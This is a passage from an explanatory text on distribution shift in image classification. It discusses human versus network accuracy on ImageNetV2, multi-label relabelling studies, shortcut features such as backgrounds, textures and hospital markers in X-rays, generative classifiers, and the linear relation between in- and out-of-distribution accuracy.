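Accuracy also dropped on images that people could label quickly. On the roughly three-quarters of images that typically took the labellers a minute or less, FixRes fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while all five humans stayed above 97% on both sets. Engstrom and colleagues had attributed most of the ImageNetV2 drop to photographs that fewer crowd workers recognised. The results from trained people suggest that these photographs usually contain enough information to determine the label, and that the networks failed to use it.

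### How far to trust the human scores

All five labellers co-wrote the paper and also decided which answers counted as correct. This could inflate their scores, although it should do so on both test sets. A bigger problem is that at least three of them had helped to build one of those sets, ImageNetV2, since all four of its makers are among the paper's six authors. They had removed pictures that looked faulty to them, and they may have found the remaining ones easier than a stranger would.

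Humans A, B and C had also seen every test image, with the networks' answers, during the first review. They may have kept a sense of which labels go with which scenes, though after six months they probably didn't remember individual images among the 40,683. The best evidence therefore comes from D and E, who had never seen the test images. Their accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and both beat every network on both sets.

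With only 1,000 images from each set, the 95% margin on one person's drop is up to about two points either way, so a measured drop of less than one point does not establish that the person's true drop is that small. The evidence that FixRes lost more accuracy than the humans is stronger. FixRes lost 5.0 points more than Human D, who had the largest drop of the five, and the margin on that difference is about three points even if their errors are treated as independent. On ImageNetV2, a lead as large as Human B's over FixRes would arise by chance in about 2 of 10,000 such tests if the two were equally accurate. The evidence is weaker on the original images, where the best human's lead over FixRes has a p-value of 0.037.

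The scoring may also be slightly unfair to networks. Every human answer went through the final review, but a network's answer counts as wrong if no reviewer has marked it correct, even if nobody has considered it. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues measured this effect in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), using a network with three billion parameters. Under the 2020 labels, the network made 676 apparent mistakes on the original images. Nobody had reviewed its answer in 221 of these cases, and a panel of five accepted the answer or rejected the old label in 140 of those 221. These 140 cases amount to less than one point of accuracy, too little to explain a drop of 5.9 points.

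After the panel reviewed the remaining mistakes, 378 of the original 676 still counted as mistakes. The others, nearly half, were correct, debatable or due to a bad label. About 40% of the 378 were major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes. The paper's title refers to unbaked bagels that were labelled "dough" and that the network classified as "bagel". Multi-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%, slightly above Human E's score in 2020, but no human took the test under the corrected labels. The panel also checked only answers already counted as wrong, so its review could raise the network's score but not lower it. On ImageNetV2 the network made much the same kinds of mistakes as on the original images, and 41.5% of them were major.

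The labellers had also spent months working with ImageNet's classes and had a guide to consult during the test, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well an ordinary person would do. The experiment does show that equal accuracy on both sets is possible. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with new labellers and current models.

### Does multi-label scoring explain the drop?

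Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, disagree with the conclusion that ImageNetV2 exposes a weakness in the networks. They tested 315 networks trained on ImageNet, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the networks lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one. The researchers attribute the difference to pictures with more than one valid label, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 but only 16% of the original set. On this view, the networks lose more points in top-1 accuracy because their answers on ImageNetV2 are more often valid but different from the recorded label.

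The two percentages, however, are based on labels from different relabelling projects. Anzaku and colleagues used the ReaL labels for the original images and, for ImageNetV2, the labels described in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). In the ReaL project, crowd workers saw only half of the images, with about seven candidate labels per image. In the ImageNetV2 project, two annotators saw every image with 20 candidates, and more experienced annotators then reviewed 6,425 of the 10,000 images. This produced about 1.9 labels per image, compared with 1.2 for ReaL. A first answer is more likely to be counted as correct when more labels are accepted.

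Figures from Volkov and colleagues let us check how much the labelling procedure can matter when the images stay the same. They scored one network, EVA-02, on the original validation images under four sets of labels. Each earlier project covered a different selection of images, but EVA-02's accuracy under the original labels is close to 91% on every selection.

| Labels for the original images | Images with several labels | Images where the new labels exclude the old one | EVA-02's multi-label accuracy |
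|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 14.9% | 9% | 91.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 21.6% | 15% | 84.7% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 18.3% | 2% | 96.3% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% | 8% | 91.4% |

Changing the labels changes a single network's score by almost 12 points, as much as the drop in top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. The share of images with several labels more than doubles. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Because labels affect scores this much, a drop of less than one point between two sets with different kinds of labels could mean that a network is equally good on both, or that more generous labelling of ImageNetV2 counted its mistakes as correct.

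Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by using one procedure for both sets. Among their 2,000 test images, 30.0% of the originals and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images had several labels, according to figures that Anzaku and colleagues also cite. The difference is 4.4 points instead of 32. If networks score ten points lower on such images, as Tsipras and colleagues found for pictures with several objects, this difference would reduce top-1 accuracy by less than half a point. Even if networks scored 50 points lower, as they would if they always guessed between two valid labels, the reduction would be 2.2 points.

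Anzaku and colleagues also found a larger drop than their conclusion suggests. They write that networks on average do equally well or even better on ImageNetV2, but by their own count 237 of the 315 lose at least one point. They also tried a stricter measure. If an image has three valid labels, for example, it compares the network's top three answers with all three labels. The measure gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels, which removes the effect of having more multi-label images in one set. On this measure, drops range from 0 to 6 points, and only four networks lose less than one point.

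Multi-label scoring therefore removes some of the drop. For the networks of 2020, the most trustworthy estimate of the remaining drop is the 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues measured. However, they relabelled all three versions of ImageNetV2, and Anzaku and colleagues note that it is unclear which version the test images came from. Networks do much better on two of the versions than on the one researchers normally use, so it is hard to say how many points the scoring removed. This doesn't affect the comparison with humans, who saw the same images as the networks. Some of the 78 networks may really be steadier than FixRes, because many of the 315 are newer. Checking this would require labelling both sets with the same procedure.

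### Learning how the benchmark labels things

A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Someone who recognises everything in the picture can't know which one was recorded as the label. Beyer and colleagues calculated that, for pictures labelled "desktop computer", an observer who identified every valid label and chose one at random would match the recorded label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time.

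Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures with several objects. In 650 of their 2,156 such pictures, most workers thought the main object was something other than the labelled one, yet networks still gave the recorded label far more often than chance would allow. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a man in military uniform, which is also a class. A network can learn that pictures showing both are nearly always labelled "pickelhaube". This raises its accuracy on the validation set, because those labels come from the same procedure as the training labels, but doesn't make it better at recognising objects.

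Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared networks trained on ImageNet labels with models that learned about images in other ways. They relabelled the 31,250 validation images of 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals because the annotators weren't experts. About 38% of the images received several labels, and 4% received none. For 9.5%, the new labels didn't include the original one.

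EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's labels and has the highest accuracy on them of the models tested. SigLIP 2 learned by matching pictures with text. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 are language models that also accept images. The table's third and fourth rows follow from the share of images each model got right under both sets of labels.

| | EVA-02 | SigLIP 2 (largest version) | GPT-4o | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
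| Accuracy with the original labels | 90.1% | 84.1% | 76.4% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy with the new labels | 90.0% | 87.1% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Answers that became right | 5.7% | 7.5% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| Answers that became wrong | 5.8% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy where a single new label contradicts the old one | 27% | 34% | 38% | 39% |

Relabelling barely changed EVA-02's score, but more than a tenth of its answers switched between right and wrong. Where the new labels exclude the old one, EVA-02 gave the old label about 61% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 29% for InternVL3.5. EVA-02 probably repeated the old labels so often because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes and it learned to make them. It didn't simply memorise the validation labels, because those images aren't in ImageNet's training set.

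An expert's labels for four classes of the weasel family support this. Of the 159 images with expert labels, only 70% had a correct original label. The class "black-footed ferret", for example, consists almost entirely of domestic ferrets. Under the original labels, EVA-02 scored 73.6% on these images and GPT-4o scored 64.2%. Under the expert's labels, EVA-02 scored 80.5% and GPT-4o 84.3%. The sample is small, and GPT-4o had some help from class names that Kisel and colleagues had rewritten to fit the pictures.

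The 27% and 39% are scores on images that Kisel and colleagues selected because the new label contradicts the old one. A program that looked up the old labels would score 0% on these images and about 90% on all 31,250. Any model that usually agrees with the old labels therefore has to do badly on this subset, and the more often it agrees, the lower it will score. On images where both sets of labels agree on a single label, InternVL3.5 scores 71% and EVA-02 scores 96%, so InternVL3.5 isn't better at recognising objects in general.

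The new labels are also least reliable in this subset, because an image can end up there through a mistake by the new annotators as easily as through a mistake in the original label. The annotators reviewed these images again, with unattributed suggestions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 alongside the old and new labels. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with a single new label, they found that label completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. In about half of the disagreements, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. GPT-4o's accuracy on the images with a single contradicting label rose from 34% to 55% (it was answering a slightly different question than in the table). Some of this increase reflects real corrections, but the annotators could see GPT-4o's suggestions, and the review concentrated on images where it had been marked wrong.

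But the contrast between the models doesn't depend on this subset. Volkov and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, extended the relabelling to all 50,000 images and left out those with no valid label, which Kisel and colleagues had counted as correct for every model. EVA-02 went from 91.3% to 91.4%, and GPT-5.4, a 2026 language model, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

GPT-5.4 is still 14 points behind EVA-02, but that gap reflects the form of the test more than how well the model sees. GPT-5.4 answers in its own words, and the researchers then find the class name with the closest meaning. Kisel and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same 625 images in several ways. It matched the original label 99.6% of the time when it had to choose between that label and three random ones, 90.7% when the alternatives were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it, and 74.7% when it had to choose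 from all 1,000 classes. The change in a model's accuracy after relabelling is more informative than the gap between models, because the answers stay the same and only the labels change.

Part of the ImageNetV2 drop may also come from networks learning ImageNet's labelling habits. ImageNetV2 came from later searches and different workers, so the choice of which object to label in a crowded picture may follow slightly different habits. A network that has learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name would then match the recorded label less often on ImageNetV2. It would lose top-1 accuracy but not multi-label accuracy. That would fit the smaller drops that Shankar and colleagues found under multi-label scoring, even though the two sets have similar shares of images with several labels. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

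## Features that predict the label only in the training data

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. Anything in a picture that tends to accompany the label can be one. The usual example is a classifier for cows and camels. If most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, the colour of the ground predicts the label, but it stops doing so when someone photographs a cow on a beach. A network can also learn which of several objects in a picture ImageNet's labels tend to name, which raises its score on ImageNet but may be useless elsewhere.

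### When the background is the better clue

Suppose cows and camels are equally common. The animal's shape, as the classifier detects it, indicates the right animal in 90% of pictures, both in the training data and elsewhere. The background indicates the right animal in 95% of training pictures. Within each class, errors in the two clues are independent.

In the training distribution, shape and background indicate different labels in 14% of pictures. Only the background is right in 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% of all pictures, and only the shape is right in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, so the background is right in 68% of the disagreements. In the remaining pictures, both indicate the same label. The most accurate classifier on the training distribution therefore always gives the label that matches the background.

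| Pictures whose background matches the animal | Accuracy when following the background | Accuracy when following the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

Developers who compare the two classifiers on held-out pictures will pick the first one. It classifies every picture correctly except the 5% with a mismatched background.

For a classifier that has only these two clues, this is a concept shift. A cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow 32% of the time in the training distribution, 90% of the time if the background carries no information, and 99% of the time if only 10% of backgrounds match. Importance weights that depend only on the inputs can't correct for this, because they leave the 32% unchanged.

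If the photographs showed shape clearly enough to determine every label, the best classifier could ignore the background, but networks often use features like the background anyway. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to tell men from women in celebrity portraits where hair colour was linked to gender. When the link changed, average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate test, where the hair colours were new but had no link to gender, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 87.8%.

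### Why training uses a background it doesn't need

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this problem in deliberately easy tasks. The shape alone separates the classes perfectly, a linear rule is enough, and the background takes only two values, independent of the shape within each class. They found that models still learn to use the background for two reasons, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

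Geometric skew concerns the boundary with the widest margin, which a linear classifier approaches when trained for a long time. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The first measures the animal's shape, and is positive for cows and negative for camels. The second is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Many training cows stand on grass, and a few of those are hard to make out, with shape values as low as 0.5. Few cows stand on sand, and the lowest shape value among them is 2. The camels follow the same pattern with both signs reversed.

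A boundary based on shape alone passes within 0.5 of the nearest example. The rule

score = 0.8 × shape + 0.6 × background

keeps every example at least 1 away from the boundary. The least clear cow on grass scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the least clear cow on sand scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. No other linear rule has a wider margin, so this is the one that training approaches. But a new cow on sand with a shape value of 0.5 scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which makes it a "camel".

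The example works because the exceptions are clearer than the other pictures. This is likely when exceptions are rare, since a small group contains fewer hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how large a classifier's weights must be to fit its training examples with a fixed margin, and found that they grow with the number of examples. Let W_all be the size of the smallest shape weights that fit all the examples with a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and W_min the size needed for the exceptions alone. Their theorem limits the background's weight v:

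1 − 2√(W_min / W_all) ≤ v ≤ W_all / W_min − 1.

In the example, W_all is 2 and W_min is 0.5, so v must lie between 0 and 3. Its actual value is 0.6. As exceptions become rarer, W_min shrinks and the lower limit on v approaches 1, the value at which a changed background can cancel the whole margin. If W_min equals W_all, the upper limit is 0 and the classifier ignores the background.

Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose every cow has a shape value of 1 and every camel −1, and 95% of backgrounds match the animal. The classifier with the widest margin then uses shape alone, however rare the mismatched backgrounds are. But training begins by moving the weights towards the average example, so the first step raises the background's weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as much as the shape's. Later steps correct this only slowly, because they shrink as the loss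 falls. With an exponential loss, the background's weight levels off at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5, while the shape's weight grows with the logarithm of the training time. Halving the background's influence relative to shape therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image and added a feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't move the widest-margin boundary, so this introduced no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added feature than networks trained on the balanced one, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10.

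People may not notice such a feature. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this drop to a hidden link between the label and the difference between two colour channels. They proved their theorems only for linear classifiers, and they expect more complicated tasks to have additional causes of failure.

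### Equal test scores, different classifiers

In the first example, a classifier that keeps working after the shift has ID accuracy 5 points lower than one that doesn't. Sometimes the two classifiers have the same ID accuracy, so developers can't tell from the training data which is better. Suppose the shape is as reliable as the background, at 95%. A classifier then has 95% ID accuracy whichever clue it follows when they disagree. If only 10% of backgrounds match the label after the shift, a classifier that follows the shape is still 95% accurate, but one that follows the background drops to 10%. Which one the developers get may depend on the random numbers used at the start of training.

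D'Amour and co-authors named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the source. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but their accuracies varied more on some kinds of distorted pictures. Networks for detecting eye disease showed a similar spread on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

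Tests like this, which target one particular change, are called stress tests. The copies can differ so much that a good stress-test result for one network is weak evidence about another, even if developers trained both the same way. A hospital that retrains its model with a new seed would have to repeat the test.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to control the background in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy for all four combinations of bird and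 background.

A pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these images classified all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training images, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a 40% error rate on them would lower the average by only half a percentage point.

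The network had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning to ignore the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) did much better on the worst group.

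The images of pasted birds are artificial, but the same study found similar gaps in ordinary data. A network that predicted hair colour from portraits was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group. Blond men are the rarest group in that dataset. A language model that classified whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate on its worst group. In its training data, words such as "never" were much more common in contradictions.

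CIFAR-10 also contains shortcuts. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, found a small cluster of planes over the sea, a background that networks associate with ships. But shortcuts to one wrong class explained only part of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.1 and two similar test sets. Most of the drop came from pictures for which a group of networks spread its predictions over several classes, often because the pictures lacked clear features of their own class.

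### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that ImageNet networks classify objects more by texture than by shape. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

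Small details are useful for classifying ImageNet images. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70% top-5 accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time when the two conflicted.

Later studies cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covers the whole of each mixed image, including the background, and that participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6-by-6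 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 98% and 76%, respectively. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts.

This test is also imperfect, because shuffling adds visible seams, which may lower a network's accuracy for other reasons. But the same ResNet-50 design with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled pictures, and a version of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, kept 76%.

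*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often can't recognise the textures in the 2018 images. Participants' agreement about the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for a new set of images. The researchers also object to the score, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The 22.1% is therefore a poor measure of how much ResNet-50 relied on texture. There is better evidence that older networks relied on small local details far more than people do, and that better training reduces this.

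Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than other networks did, and networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture. Texture may be a good way to recognise a field from above. Colour can indicate disease in a tissue sample, but it can also reflect how a particular laboratory stained the slide.

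### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospital network. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained to identify an image's source was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

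The AUC of a pneumonia detector is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because most pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most other images from the NIH, so recognising the source helped the network rank them. Ranking images by their source alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

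To test whether the networks used this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
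| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the source predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the internal test. They did worse in Indiana whenever the rates were unequal. The individual Indiana figures are uncertain because that dataset contains only 39 pneumonia cases, but the internal gains are clear. This pattern is strong evidence of a shortcut, since the training sets were designed to differ only in how the cases were divided.

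The networks recognised the hospital partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A network could also perfectly separate Mount Sinai's inpatient images from those of its emergency department, which used machines from a different manufacturer and had a lower pneumonia rate. A network trained and tested at a single hospital could therefore still rely on shortcuts.

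Some shortcuts could go undetected even when a model is tested at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. It might do well on patients who have already been treated but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Recent experiments still show large drops in accuracy between hospitals. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained standard networks on images from three hospitals in Camelyon, a collection of tissue slides. Accuracy was 95.2% on held-out slides from those hospitals and 78.3% on slides from a new one. Differences in staining are a plausible cause, but the two figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

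Accuracy can also drop within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended almost a year beyond the first. The network might have relied on a shortcut, but changes in the patients or the disease could also explain the drop.

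### Classifiers that model the inputs

Most classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn P(y|x) directly. A generative classifier learns P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and picks the class with the highest P(x|y) P(y). Li and colleagues expected generative classifiers to rely less on shortcuts. Once a discriminative network can label most cows from the grass, its loss on those pictures is close to zero, so further training on them changes it little. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the cow.

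For images, the method uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, it adds noise, uses the model to remove that noise under the assumption of each class in turn, and picks the class with the smallest error. For text, it uses a small language model that predicts each word given the class. The table shows in-distribution (ID) accuracy, then accuracy under shift, which is worst-group accuracy for every dataset except Camelyon. The last column gives the best result under shift from three other methods designed to counter shortcuts.

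| Benchmark | Standard training | Generative classifier | Best other method under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% → 32.2% | 96.8% → 79.4% | 32.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 92.4% → 50.5% | 91.2% → 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Camelyon (new hospital) | 95.2% → 78.3% | 98.3% → 90.8% | 78.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images from another period) | 51.1% → 27.5% | 62.8% → 35.8% | 31.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% → 53.3% | 79.8% → 61.4% | 58.1% |

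The generative classifier did best under shift on all five benchmarks, but by a wide margin only on Waterbirds and Camelyon. On CelebA it was half a point ahead of a method that simply balances the classes. On CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the generative classifiers' gains. The image generator had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, where Li and colleagues also compared models of identical size, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier and 35.7% for the discriminative one. Also training the discriminative model to predict the text, without giving it the class, didn't improve its accuracy (35.4%).

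A generative approach can't help in the first cow-and-camel example, where the background is the more reliable clue in the training data. A perfect model of P(x|y) gives the same P(y|x), so the generative classifier would also follow the background. A generative approach can help when the animal's shape is reliable enough but ordinary training still uses the background.

Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. If the features are independent, it weights each feature in proportion to the distance between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. Suppose the shape averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the background is +1 or −1 and matches the sign for the animal 90% of the time. The ratio of the shape's weight to the background's is then 44 to 2.2, so the background hardly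 matters. If the shape's standard deviation rises to 0.6, the ratio is 2.8 to 2.2, and the background matters almost as much as the shape. In simulations with many additional noise features, Li and colleagues found that this method was more accurate than a discriminative one on the minority groups when the standard deviation was 0.15, but less accurate both in and out of distribution when the standard deviation was 0.6.

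They also trained every model from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show whether generative classifiers beat pretrained networks. The pretrained ResNet-50 in the 2019 Waterbirds experiment reached 60.0% on the worst group with ordinary training, nearly twice the 32.2% in the table. A diffusion classifier also has to process many noisy copies of each picture for every possible class, which Li and colleagues consider too much computation to be practical at present.

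## Predicting accuracy on shifted data

Across large collections of models, ID accuracy is usually a very good predictor of OOD accuracy, even though a classifier that follows a shortcut can gain accuracy on its training distribution while losing it elsewhere. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data from the training distribution. For most shifts, the points lie close to a straight line on the probit scale.

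On this scale, an accuracy becomes Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which stretches the range near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The step from 50% to 69% is as long as the step from 97.7% to 99.4%. A line on this scale has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + c.

If m is 0.9 and c is −0.3, models with ID accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% have predicted OOD accuracies of 68%, 88% and 96%. The table gives some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

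| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet pictures of the same classes) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (camera traps), after pretraining on ImageNet | New locations | 66 | 0.881 |
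| iWildCam, without pretraining | New locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Small differences in R² matter when the goal is to predict one model's accuracy. Suppose the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. For a model near 90% accuracy, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical prediction error of about 0.9 percentage points, and an R² of 0.88 to about 3 points.

Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fall on the same line as modern networks. Training a network for longer, or on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, only moves it along this line.

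Some shifts don't follow this pattern. On Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. Another exception is CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, a separate random change to every pixel value, where R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that the changes to different pixels varied together as pixel values do in photographs.

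### Effective robustness

If a new training method raises OOD accuracy, the cause may simply be that it also raised ID accuracy. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend for ordinary models predicts at ID accuracy x. Suppose model A has 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, and model B has 90% and 76%. The example line above predicts 68% for A and 80% for B, so A's effective robustness is +7 points and B's is −4.

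B is still the better choice for a user because it is more accurate on both distributions. Effective robustness measures how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its in-distribution accuracy, so it can be high even when a method makes the model less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. In one of their tests, which scores a model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For ResNet-50 networks, however, this training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points.

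Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them built with some method for improving robustness. On new collections of photographs, most of these 86 had no higher OOD accuracy than ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, but they were only about one or two points above the trend on ImageNetV2, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. Later models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, are more clearly above the trend.

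The measure also depends on having the right baseline β. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Because the trend bends sharply there, Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side. With a single line, some models would have seemed more or less robust because of a feature of the test set.

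### Why the accuracies fall on a line

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a mathematical model. Two classes form round clouds of points with opposite centres, and a linear classifier separates them. If the distance from a class centre to the boundary is z standard deviations, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(z). The shift multiplies the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so this movement barely affects accuracy. The new accuracy is about Φ(αz/γ).

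The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's accuracy on the probit scale by the same number, α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%. The linear relationship no longer holds if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifiers, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. The second possibility led to the experiment with matched noise.

*Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* covers a broader class of training methods. As settings such as the amount of training data vary, in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance follow a monotonic relation, but the relation is linear only under further conditions. Different kinds of methods can follow different curves.

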